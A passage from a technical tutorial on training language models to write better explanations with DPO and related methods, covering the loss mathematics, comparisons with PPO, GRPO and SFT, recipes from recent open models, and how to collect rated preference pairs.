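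| Explanation | Share won against A | Share won against B | Share won against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest score, about 0.31 above A, and at a beta of 0.1 DPO multiplies the odds of B over A by about 21. Without C in the data, DPO would have multiplied the odds of A over B by 58. B may well be the better compromise, since no reader ranks it last. But DPO favors B over A only because the data includes C, an explanation that no reader ranks first.

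Pooling readers' preferences can produce a circular ranking even when each reader is consistent. If a third of readers rank the explanations A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds of all readers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Wills and colleagues report that Dong and colleagues (2026) trace part of the error of score-based models to such circular rankings.

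### One label per pair

All these examples assume that many people judged each pair, but a typical preference dataset has one label per pair. With one label, the share of judges who preferred the chosen output is always 100 per cent, and the log-odds of 100 per cent are infinite. No finite reward gap fits best, because a larger one always fits a little better. A few more labels per pair do not reliably solve this, because if 80 per cent of readers prefer A, three randomly chosen readers will all pick A about half the time.

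Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that beta has no effect in this situation. The best policy's log-odds move by the reward gap divided by beta, and an infinite gap divided by any beta is still infinite. To confirm this, they trained small policies to choose among three actions, using one comparison for each pair. The first action beat both others, and the second beat the third. After 18,000 steps, DPO had converged on always choosing the first action for every value of beta they tried.

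Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. For judgements that follow the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. On that scale, going from a 98 to a 99 per cent chance of winning counts for about 18 times as much as going from 50 to 51. IPO maximises the chance of winning itself, so the two improvements count equally and no preference is worth an infinite amount. The resulting loss for a pair is

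$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}$$

where *h* is the change in the log-odds of the chosen output over the rejected one since training began. DPO's loss keeps falling as *h* grows, whereas IPO's has a minimum at 1/(2β) and rises on either side. At a beta of 0.1 the target is 5. If 60 per cent of labels favour A and 40 per cent favour B, the targets of +5 and −5 average out at +1.

The table shows the factor by which each method, trained to its optimum on this one pair, multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B:

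| Labels favouring A | DPO, beta 1 | DPO, beta 0.1 | IPO, beta 1 | IPO, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 58 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 4 | 1 million | 1.3 | 20 |
| 99% | 99 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 | 134 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 1.6 | 148 |

In practice, DPO training does not reach the bottom row, because developers stop after a limited number of steps and a network cannot adjust its behaviour on one pair without affecting similar ones. If the network can't distinguish 100 similar pairs, and 60 of the labels favour the more detailed explanation, it will learn something close to a 60:40 preference for detail. But a large network can distinguish the pairs and memorise each label. RLHF is partly protected because reward models in practice underfit their labels and produce moderate, finite scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this accidental protection because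 it has no reward model.

Their own experiments cover only toy problems, and comparisons on language models give mixed results. Yang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct using AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with a baseline's. The length-corrected scores were 20.4 per cent for IPO and 25.1 per cent for DPO. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on exam questions from many subjects. The model answered 31.7 per cent correctly with IPO and 27.1 per cent with DPO. IPO controls overfitting to single labels, but it can't recover from them how strongly readers prefer one answer. If each pair has one label, a pair that readers would split 51:49 gets the same full target as one they would split 99:1.

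Even when the original annotations show people's uncertainty, it tends to be lost before training. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) criticises DPO-style methods for assuming deterministic labels even though popular datasets contain variable and noisy human judgements. A simple precaution is to keep minority judgements as separate records, so that a 60:40 split enters the loss as 60 pairs preferring one response and 40 preferring the other.

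### Pairs that cover what the policy may write

The DPO loss depends only on outputs that appear in the data. Suppose the reference model gives explanations A, B and C a probability of one-third each, and readers compare only A and B, preferring A 60% of the time. At a beta of 1, the loss is lowest when A is 1.5 times as probable as B. Policies with probabilities of 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33 or 0.03, 0.02 and 0.95 both satisfy this, but the second nearly always produces C, which nobody has judged. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the same kind of example for IPO.

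In RLHF, the policy generates its own outputs during training, so when it generates C, the reward model scores C and the KL penalty applies. The KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.01 for the first of these policies and 0.87 for the second, so RLHF would produce the second only if the reward model gave C a high score. That score could be wrong, since the reward model wasn't trained on judgements of C either. DPO has no penalty on C, and when a policy lowers the probability of both A and B, the lost probability must go to other outputs, which may include C. This is one reason likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of the chosen outputs, can do harm.

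No dataset can cover every text, so in practice DPO relies on the network to generalize from a few outputs to similar ones. Rafailov and colleagues try to keep the training outputs close to what the reference model would write. They sample both outputs in each pair from the fine-tuned model that then serves as the reference. For public datasets whose source model is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen outputs and use that as the reference. A developer who instead uses pairs written by a much stronger model may be training on explanations that the policy would almost never produce, with no judgments of the policy's own typical mistakes.

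In 2024, Song and colleagues proposed a condition on coverage and argued that DPO needs it to reach the best policy. Under this condition, no available policy may make any output more than a fixed number of times as probable as the reference model does. If that number is small, the condition rules out policies like the one that almost always wrote C. Gopalan and colleagues show that the condition is not sufficient. In their example, the reference model gives all three possible outputs equal probability, and DPO still makes the policy worse.

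### A policy able to represent the reward

That example is the one-parameter policy that shifts probability between an output worth 2 and the best output, worth 3. DPO moves it the wrong way because most comparisons are between the output worth 2 and a third output, worth 1. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, DPO picks the reward that best predicts people's choices from those its policy can represent, weighting each pair of outputs by how often the data compare it. If the policy can represent the true reward, these weights affect only how precisely DPO estimates it. If it can't, they affect which policy DPO approaches as the data grows. In the example, DPO would have moved the policy the right way if most comparisons had been between the outputs worth 2 and 3.

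The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each output in the data. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent, and a penalty limits how much they absorb of what the policy could learn. In the example, the rewards 2, 3 and 1 split into −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can represent, and 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which the extra numbers absorb. The policy then learns to favour the best output, as it would under RLHF. The proof holds when beta is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point.

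Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on the exam questions mentioned above and found large gains. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4 per cent correctly before preference training. After training on general preference data, it answered 27.1 per cent correctly with DPO and 39.3 per cent with AuxDPO. After training on questions from the same exam, the figures were 46.6 and 52.0 per cent. The gains may not come from the mechanism in the theory, however. Two free numbers per pair can also absorb the effect of noisy or unanimous labels, which would reduce the overfitting that IPO addresses, and a model with billions of parameters can represent a much wider range of rewards than a policy with one parameter.

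Mohri and Zhong prove more broadly that, for neural networks, a nearly minimal DPO loss gives no general guarantee that the model ranks outputs correctly. Their proof uses a pair of outputs so similar that every available model gives them almost the same score. A model that scores them exactly equal then has almost the lowest loss possible, yet it fails to rank the better one first. The theorem is correct, but its practical importance depends on how much such pairs matter. If two explanations differ by one synonym, misranking them makes very little difference to the reader.

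Their remedy, SA-DPO, follows the same intuition by requiring the score gap to exceed a margin that grows with the difference in meaning between the two outputs. It won 58.5 per cent of head-to-head comparisons of generated text. Their analysis also favours IPO's squared loss over DPO's logistic loss for models of limited capacity. For explanations, the assumption that a larger difference in meaning deserves a larger margin is doubtful, because a single wrong word, such as "more dense" for "less dense", can ruin an otherwise identical text.

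### Does the reference model have to be good enough?

Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF share a goal only when RLHF's best policy gives every chosen output a higher probability than the rejected one. For this to hold, the reference model's log-odds of the chosen output over the rejected one must be greater than the negative of the reward gap divided by beta.

The claim is easy to test on a pair for which the Bradley-Terry model holds and the policy is flexible. If a share *p* of judges prefer the better output, the average DPO loss at margin *m* is

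$$-\,p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The expected DPO loss on a pair of responses is lowest when σ(*m*) = *p*, where *m* is the margin and *p* is the probability that the first response is preferred. Under the Bradley-Terry model, *p* is σ of the reward gap, so the best margin equals the reward gap. The margin is beta times the change in log-odds from the reference model, so DPO shifts the reference log-odds by the reward gap divided by beta. RLHF's best policy shifts them by the same amount, and in both cases the shift does not depend on the reference log-odds.

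If the reference model's log-odds for the better output over the worse one are −6, the reward gap is 0.4 and beta is 0.1, then DPO and RLHF both raise the log-odds by 4, to −2. The worse output was 403 times as probable as the better one before training and is still 7.4 times as probable afterwards. Yang and colleagues' condition fails here, even though DPO and RLHF produce the same policy. That policy still favours the worse output because the penalty for leaving the reference model outweighs the small reward gap.

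In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of the log-odds. They argue instead that DPO and RLHF have different optima, because DPO's loss keeps falling as the log-odds rise, while the log-odds of RLHF's best policy are finite. Their proof takes RLHF's best policy, raises the log-odds slightly and shows that the DPO loss falls. In the example, raising the margin from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the loss from 0.513 to 0.437 on records in which the judge chose the better output. But about 40 per cent of the judges chose the other output, and when their records are included, the average loss rises from 0.673 to 0.677.

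The proof works only if the labels are unanimous. In that case it also works for good reference models, because the change in loss it computes does not depend on the reference log-odds. The two methods differ here because of the known problem with unanimous labels and the assumption that RLHF knows the true reward. A reward model fitted to the same labels would have no finite optimum either.

Yang and colleagues' argument is still reasonable in practice. Most datasets have one label per pair, and DPO's updates on a pair can shrink before the model makes the chosen output more likely than the rejected one. They also argue that a bad result is easier to diagnose in RLHF, where a developer can inspect the reward model or reduce beta, while DPO's loss curve looks healthy throughout.

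In a test of Llama 3 8B Instruct on a standard preference dataset, with beta set to 0.1, the condition failed for 45.5 per cent of pairs. This figure is hard to interpret because the reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 47, while the average shift due to reward was only 0.2. Whether the condition held therefore depended almost entirely on which output was more probable under the reference model. The probability of a whole text depends heavily on its length. An excellent explanation of 200 tokens will usually be less probable, as an exact string, than a mediocre one of 50, and no sensible training would reverse that.

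Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected outputs from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the data, then ran preference training on the rest. DPO scored between 15.5 and 17.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, while their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), scored between 24.3 and 27.6 per cent. With the undamaged model, CPO led by only 1.5 points, though a different judge model scored that comparison. A poor reference model evidently hurts DPO, even if the theorem doesn't explain why.

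CPO adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for giving chosen outputs higher probability than rejected ones. In the loss, this term subtracts an amount from the DPO margin, so training has to push each pair further before its weight fades. In the example with log-odds of −6, subtracting 0.2 would move the target from −2 to 0, and subtracting more would make the better output more probable than the worse one. CPO thus guarantees the order of each pair but gives up RLHF's balance between reward and drift.

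The published formula for this amount may not work in practice. It multiplies a constant (0.25 in the main experiments) by the sum of the reciprocals of the outputs' reference probabilities. For two short explanations with log-probabilities of −40 and −38, the result is about 7 × 10¹⁶, which is larger than any realistic margin. Every pair would therefore keep its full weight throughout training, as in the unweighted training that produced meaningless summaries for Rafailov and colleagues. A working implementation presumably computes a smaller amount, for example from probabilities averaged per token.

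If a policy is still more likely to produce bad explanations than good ones, developers also have simpler options. One is to lower beta. With a reward gap of 0.4 and reference log-odds of −6, any beta below about 0.067 makes the better output more likely under either DPO or RLHF, but the policy also drifts more elsewhere. Another is more supervised fine-tuning on good explanations before preference training, which would raise the starting log-odds directly.

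## When to choose DPO over reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning

A developer who wants a model to write better explanations can fine-tune it on good examples, train it on preference pairs with DPO, or run reinforcement learning against a reward. The choice depends on what data the developer has, whether a program or another model can score new outputs during training, and how much computing and engineering time they have.

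SFT needs only good outputs to copy and one model in memory. DPO needs preference pairs and a reference model. PPO, the usual algorithm in RLHF, also needs a reward model and a critic. The critic predicts the finished text's reward from a partly written output, which gives PPO a baseline for measuring whether the output did better or worse than expected. Liu and colleagues point out that the critic increases computation and memory use.

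For anyone who already has pairs, DPO is clearly easier than PPO. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether it works as well.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the film review task, a classifier that labels text as positive or negative supplied the true reward, so they could measure the reward each method earned at a given KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO used the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model's.

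For the second task, they trained GPT-J, an openly available model, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the results with summaries that people had written. DPO's summaries won about 61 per cent of these comparisons and PPO's won 57 per cent, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures make the choice more random. At high temperatures, PPO's results could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. The researchers also tested both models on news articles, which neither had trained on. DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26 per cent.

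The third task was answering a single question or request, with training data from 170,000 conversations between people and an AI assistant. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 sampling, or slightly better. In best-of-128 sampling, a fine-tuned model writes 128 answers to each question and a reward model picks one, which takes far too much computation for ordinary use. Rafailov and colleagues treated this method as a rough stand-in for PPO. They also tried a publicly available PPO model, but could not get it to beat Pythia-2.8B, the untuned model they started from in their own dialogue training. The dialogue result therefore compares DPO with PPO only indirectly.

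Since GPT-4 had judged most of these contests, the researchers compared its verdicts with people's. They set DPO's summaries against PPO's, and with 272 respondents, DPO won 58 per cent of the time. Sampling error on that figure is about six points either way. GPT-4's verdict depended on the instructions it received:

| Judge | DPO's share of wins against PPO | Agreement with a human judge |
|---|---|---|
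| People | 58% | 65% |
| GPT-4, asked for the better and more concise summary | 54% | 67% |
| GPT-4, asked only for the better summary | 47% | 70% |

GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other, so it is a reasonable substitute for a human judge on single comparisons. But one change to its instructions moved DPO's win rate by seven points and changed which method won. DPO's lead of 61 to 57 per cent is smaller than that shift, so it is weak evidence that DPO writes better summaries. The human comparison is stronger evidence, though only for one task and one PPO model.

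### Comparisons with well-tuned reinforcement learning

A year later, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that PPO had looked poor in academic tests because researchers had run it badly. They trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on programming problems. After SFT, the model solved 38.6 per cent of the introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with ordinary settings cut this to 18.0 per cent. Three changes then raised it to 44.4 per cent: rescaling the measure of how much each output beat expectations, using much larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy.

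They compared PPO tuned this way with DPO and with iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples new outputs from the latest model, labels them and trains again.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Share of answers rated safe | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness relative to an existing model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
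| Competition programming problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

DPO's score of zero on the programming test is weak evidence about how well it would improve explanations. Its preference pairs came from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, and after one pass over them the model wrote meaningless fragments of code. PPO's reward came from running the test cases, which is a nearly perfect check of whether a program works. Iterative DPO used the same kind of feedback and still scored below SFT, so better pairs alone were not enough to fix the problem.

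The dialogue test is closer to explanation, since no program can check the answers. PPO still outperformed DPO, but by a smaller margin. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42 per cent of cases and DPO's in 30 per cent, and called the rest ties. Iterative DPO closed nearly two-thirds of the gap in reward score.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found an even smaller difference in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained 13-billion-parameter models with each method on the same preference data, and PPO scored only 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across their tests. PPO did worse on truthfulness, which matters for explanations. The choice of preference data affected the results more than the choice of algorithm, so a team with a fixed budget may gain more from better preference judgements than from building a reinforcement learning system.

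A more recent comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), covers mathematics, where an answer key exists. It uses about 240 training runs in one shared framework on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 58.0 per cent of a set of school maths problems after online reinforcement learning and 49.1 per cent after DPO. On harder competition problems, five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another. Li suggests that much of the difference on the school problems came from writing answers in the required format. The study has no result for online reinforcement learning with the larger models, so it does not show whether the advantage lasts as models grow.

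### Why fresh outputs help

In most of these results, online training does better than offline training on a fixed set of pairs. In online training, the policy generates new outputs and is updated using their scores. The advantage is surprising at first sight, because neither a reward model trained on the same pairs nor sampling from the policy adds any human judgements to those DPO already uses.

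*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explains the gap by itself. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling the better of two outputs from the worse, but they were not as good at writing.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes a cleaner test that uses the DPO loss for both kinds of training. The researchers trained the policy and a reward model on the same summary comparisons, starting both from the same fine-tuned model. For the online version, the policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new training pair. Only the training data differed, yet the online version performed clearly better. A round of online training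 even improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human judgements.

The researchers then tested several explanations for online training's advantage over DPO. Adding prompts to nearly triple the data barely changed the win rate, which suggests that online training doesn't help merely by supplying more examples. Online training also still improved on DPO when all the comparisons came from one model's outputs. This suggests that its advantage doesn't depend on reward models benefiting more than policies from comparisons of many different models' outputs.

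The researchers' preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the pairs, and online training then looks for a policy that scores well under that rule. DPO has to find the policy directly among a much larger set of possibilities. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. Separate reward models also predicted unseen human choices better than DPO's implicit reward did. This evidence is indirect, and the researchers claim only that the hypothesis survived their tests better than the others.

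If they are right, explanations probably show the same gap, because it is easier to recognise a clear account of why ice floats than to write one. But the argument holds only if the reward model has learned the right rule, because fresh samples won't correct a reward model that favours padding.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out mathematically when RLHF or DPO should perform better. The following results assume unlimited data. If the reward model can represent people's true preferences but the policy is too limited to represent the best behaviour, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and online sampling may not close the gap. If the policy is flexible but the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF because it learns from people's judgements directly, without using the limited reward model. When both are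 limited in the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

Researchers compared RLHF with online DPO on GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, by freezing parts of the networks so that training could not adjust them. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers and used an accurate reward model. Online DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model and let training adjust the whole policy.

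With limited data, DPO has a further disadvantage. Suppose a reward depends on only *k* out of *d* features of a text, such as whether an explanation gives a cause and whether it defines its terms. With *n* comparisons, the squared error of a suitably fitted reward model shrinks roughly as

$$\frac{k \log d}{n}$$

while DPO's shrinks no faster than *d*/*n*. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 345/*n* against 1,000/*n*. DPO is less efficient because the policy writes one token at a time. It has to learn how promising each unfinished text is, and this depends on everything the reference model might write next, so a simple preference turns into a complicated target. The proof covers only outputs of two tokens in a simplified model. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, though, separate reward models also did better than DPO's implicit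 reward as the data ran short.

Shi and colleagues think their theory also explains why DPO beat PPO in 2023, since the reward model in that experiment was weak. But a weak reward model can't fully explain the results, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward on the film reviews. That result seems more likely to come from the kind of poor PPO tuning that Xu and colleagues found.

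### When examples are enough

SFT is the natural starting point when somebody has already written good explanations, and sometimes it is also the best method. In Li's experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 54.4 per cent of school maths problems after SFT on worked solutions, five percentage points more than after DPO. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 83.9 per cent after DPO but only 76.4 per cent after SFT, barely more than the 75.8 per cent it solved without fine-tuning. The larger model apparently had little left to learn from copying the worked solutions.

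*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of fully open models, describes a more extreme case. Further SFT on answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made the Olmo model worse. The developers then built preference pairs with the same kind of answers as the chosen responses and answers from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs improved the model on many tests, so it could still learn from the contrast between good and bad answers after imitating good ones had stopped helping.

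In the 2023 summarisation test, too, extra SFT on the chosen summaries gave no significant improvement. A developer can easily check whether SFT has reached this limit by having readers compare the fine-tuned model's explanations with the examples it learned from. If readers can't tell which are better, more examples of the same quality are unlikely to help, and the budget is better spent on preference comparisons.

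### Methods for other kinds of data

Some developers have neither preference pairs for DPO nor example answers for supervised fine-tuning. A help site, for instance, may record only whether each reader marked an explanation as useful. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can train on these single ratings. It raises the implicit reward of outputs marked good and lowers that of outputs marked bad, using a formula based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. Like DPO, KTO needs a reference model.

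Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) uses ordinary pairs but drops the reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two outputs, and requires the chosen one to lead by a set margin γ:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^{+}|}\log \pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^{-}|}\log \pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in an output. A 50-token explanation with a log-probability of −40 averages −0.8 per token, and a 20-token one with −38 averages −1.9, so the longer text scores higher although it is less probable as a whole. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) also works without a reference model. It adds a preference term to the SFT loss, which combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage.

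Dropping the reference model saves memory, but developers can get much of this saving in DPO by computing the reference log-probabilities beforehand. Dropping it also removes the fixed point from which DPO measures change. In Li's tests, SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2 points above it on one with 7 billion. None of the 19 variants Li tested at the smaller size was significantly better than plain DPO. The format of the available data is therefore a better reason to choose a variant than the variant's published scores.

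Online DPO needs prompts and a way to score outputs, usually a reward model or a judge model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the current policy generates several outputs for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs form a pair for a DPO step. The loop then repeats with the updated policy. This keeps DPO's simple loss and needs no critic, but the developer now needs a reward model and has to spend compute on constant sampling.

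Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that also does without a critic. The policy writes a group of outputs for one prompt, and the group's own average serves as the expected score. The advantage of output *j*, which has reward *r*ⱼ, is

$$\hat A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *G* is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. If four explanations score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the tokens of the first explanation more likely and those of the last less likely, and leaves the other two alone. In the version that *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets out, a limit on each token's change in probability keeps a single update from going too far. A group whose outputs all score the same has no advantages to learn from,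 and the Olmo 3 developers discard such groups.

GRPO works best with a reward that a program can compute, such as whether a sum is right. For explanations, the reward could be the share of comprehension questions that a reader model answers correctly after reading the text. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) extends online reinforcement learning to creative writing and decision advice by specifying what a good answer to each prompt should contain. Such methods leave fewer tasks for which DPO is the only practical option, provided that the specifications capture what readers value.

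### DPO in recent open models

The developers of Tülu 3, released in November 2024, used DPO between SFT and a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same order for the OLMo 2 models. In the smallest of these, with 1 billion parameters, the last stage raised the average score from 40.6 after DPO to 42.7. Olmo 3 kept the sequence, with 200,000 preference pairs in the middle stage. Its report gives scores for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model after each stage:

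| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended answers (AlpacaEval 2) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Instructions that a program can check (IFEval) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

DPO accounts for 6.7 of the 8.2 points gained on open-ended answers, the test closest to explanation. On instructions where compliance can be checked, DPO slightly lowered scores, and reinforcement learning produced all of the improvement. Reinforcement learning started from a model that DPO had already improved, so it might have gained more on open-ended answers if it had come first.

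Reports from 2026 describe more varied recipes, including two with no preference stage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going straight from SFT to a variant of GRPO. It explains that a program could check the answer to every prompt used, so there was no need for a reward model whose errors might dominate training. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a similar path, with heavy SFT followed by only 200 steps of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

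*Rufus-Air* (2026) considered DPO for improving open-ended quality, which no program can check, but chose reinforcement learning so that the reward would act on the model's own outputs instead of a fixed dataset. This stage required no new judgements because it used public prompts and a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, with scores reduced for overlong answers. Good public reward models thus remove one of DPO's main attractions, which is not having to train a reward model. However, a general-purpose reward model may not score explanations as a physics teacher would.

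DPO remains attractive where sampling takes a lot of computation. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies DPO to about 21,000 pairs of recorded attempts to train an agent for long research tasks, because online reinforcement learning would have required the agent to carry out such tasks repeatedly during training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, evaluates offline DPO, online DPO, reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning followed by online DPO. Its rewards for reinforcement learning come only from checking or running outputs, so a preference stage can address qualities that those checks miss.

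### Choosing a method

Lambert concludes that reinforcement learning performs slightly better than DPO, but advises most practitioners to begin with DPO on synthetic pairs, in which a model supplies the judgements. This advice suits explanations well because a DPO run takes little enough compute to repeat several times with different data, and developers can use it to check whether the model being trained can learn from the judgements. Moving to online training makes sense once the developers have a scorer that agrees with their readers, because the model will learn to exploit the scorer's errors during online training.

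| What the developer has | Reasonable choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Good example explanations, no comparisons | SFT | Little gain once the model writes as well as the examples |
| Preference pairs, no trusted scorer | SFT, then DPO | Training sees only the outputs in the pairs |
| Single ratings of good or bad | KTO | No direct comparison of two answers to one prompt |
| Preference pairs, but no room for a reference model | SimPO or ORPO | No fixed point for measuring drift |
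| A trusted reward model or judge model, limited engineering time | Online DPO | Constant sampling, and errors in the scorer |
| A computable reward, and experience with reinforcement learning | GRPO or PPO | More computing and tuning |

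## Collecting judgements and building preference pairs

To build DPO training data for explanations, a team chooses questions, generates several explanations for each, has people or a judge model assess them, and turns the assessments into preference pairs. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair later because the DPO loss treats every pair as a true preference.

### Prompts and candidates

The prompts should resemble the questions users will ask, with extra weight on those the model explains badly. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to find such questions. Over about a year, seven scholars of Islamic ethics and law wrote questions and compared answers from three models side by side, including the model the team meant to train. Seeing more than three long answers at once overloaded the scholars. The scholars labelled each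 answer great, acceptable or unacceptable, and kept a question only if at least one answer was unacceptable.

The experts sometimes started from a distinction that a good answer should draw, then wrote a question to test whether the models drew it. A physics teacher could test the distinction between weight and density by asking why an iceberg floats while a steel bolt sinks. Questions written this way are harder than average, so a dataset should also include ordinary ones.

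Candidate explanations can come from the model in training, from other models or from people. Pairs sampled from the model itself are called on-policy data, and they contain the mistakes that training should remove. But if the model never explains a topic well, such as tides, none of its samples will make a good chosen output. In such cases, Sencar's experts wrote a better answer, edited a model's answer or adapted outside sources. The team then paired the result with an answer the experts had marked unacceptable.

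### A rubric that puts correctness first

A rubric is a written list of criteria for the raters. Without one, raters tend to merge correctness, clarity and length into a single verdict, and can prefer a fluent answer despite a false statement in it. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, counted such conflicts in several datasets. The preferred answer was the incorrect one 71 per cent of the time in pairs of model-written answers to school maths problems, and 58 per cent of the time for a set of science questions.

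A rubric for explanations can prevent this by fixing the order of the decisions:

1. Does the explanation say anything false, or name a cause that would not produce the effect? If so, mark it incorrect and copy out the error.
2. Does it answer the question?
3. Of the explanations that pass both checks, which would the intended reader understand best?
4. Ignore length, confident tone and formatting unless they affect understanding.

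An explanation that passes the checks is preferred over one that fails, no matter how well the failing one is written, and two incorrect explanations are never paired with each other. Sencar's experts also treated factual accuracy as a threshold that every answer had to meet.

Recording correctness separately also lets developers check a finished dataset. Liu and Yan add up the preferred outputs' advantage on a criterion in the pairs where those outputs do better, then divide by their total disadvantage in the other pairs. A ratio below 1 predicts that DPO will make the model worse on that criterion. For example, if the preferred explanation averages 0.5 fewer errors in 70 pairs and 2 more errors in the other 30, the ratio is 35/60, or 0.58. Training would then tend to add errors, even though the preferred explanation is more accurate in most pairs.

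This ratio correctly predicted, for each of six datasets, whether it needed correcting. Liu and Yan correct a dataset by giving the conflicting pairs less weight. For factual errors, relabelling those pairs by the rubric seems better, because there is no reason to keep a preference for a false explanation.

### Raters and the form of their judgements

Raters have to be able to detect the errors that matter. Physicists can check whether an account of floating ice is true, but they are poor judges of whether a twelve-year-old would follow it. It makes sense for experts to assess correctness and intended readers to assess clarity. Developers can test prospective raters on explanations with known errors and keep the people who find the errors.

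Raters can compare explanations in pairs or score each one on a scale. Five explanations need only five scores, but comparing every pair takes ten comparisons. Scores also show how far apart two explanations are and whether the better one is any good. A comparison produces a winner even when both explanations are bad. However, people use scales differently, so one rater's 4 may be another's 3. Comparisons avoid this problem, as does having the same person score every explanation of a question. A reasonable compromise is to check each explanation for correctness on a pass-or-fail basis, then compare those that pass for clarity.

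### Measuring agreement

At least two people should label some of the same items, so that developers can see how far the labels depend on who gave them. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading because two people who guessed at random would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreements and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The table shows two raters' verdicts on 100 pairs of explanations, A and B:

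| | Rater 2 prefers A | Rater 2 prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 prefers A | 45 | 15 |
| Rater 1 prefers B | 10 | 30 |

The two raters agree on 75 of 100 pairs. Rater 1 picks A 60 per cent of the time and rater 2 picks it 55 per cent of the time, so by chance they would agree on 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 51 per cent of pairs. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) = 0.49.

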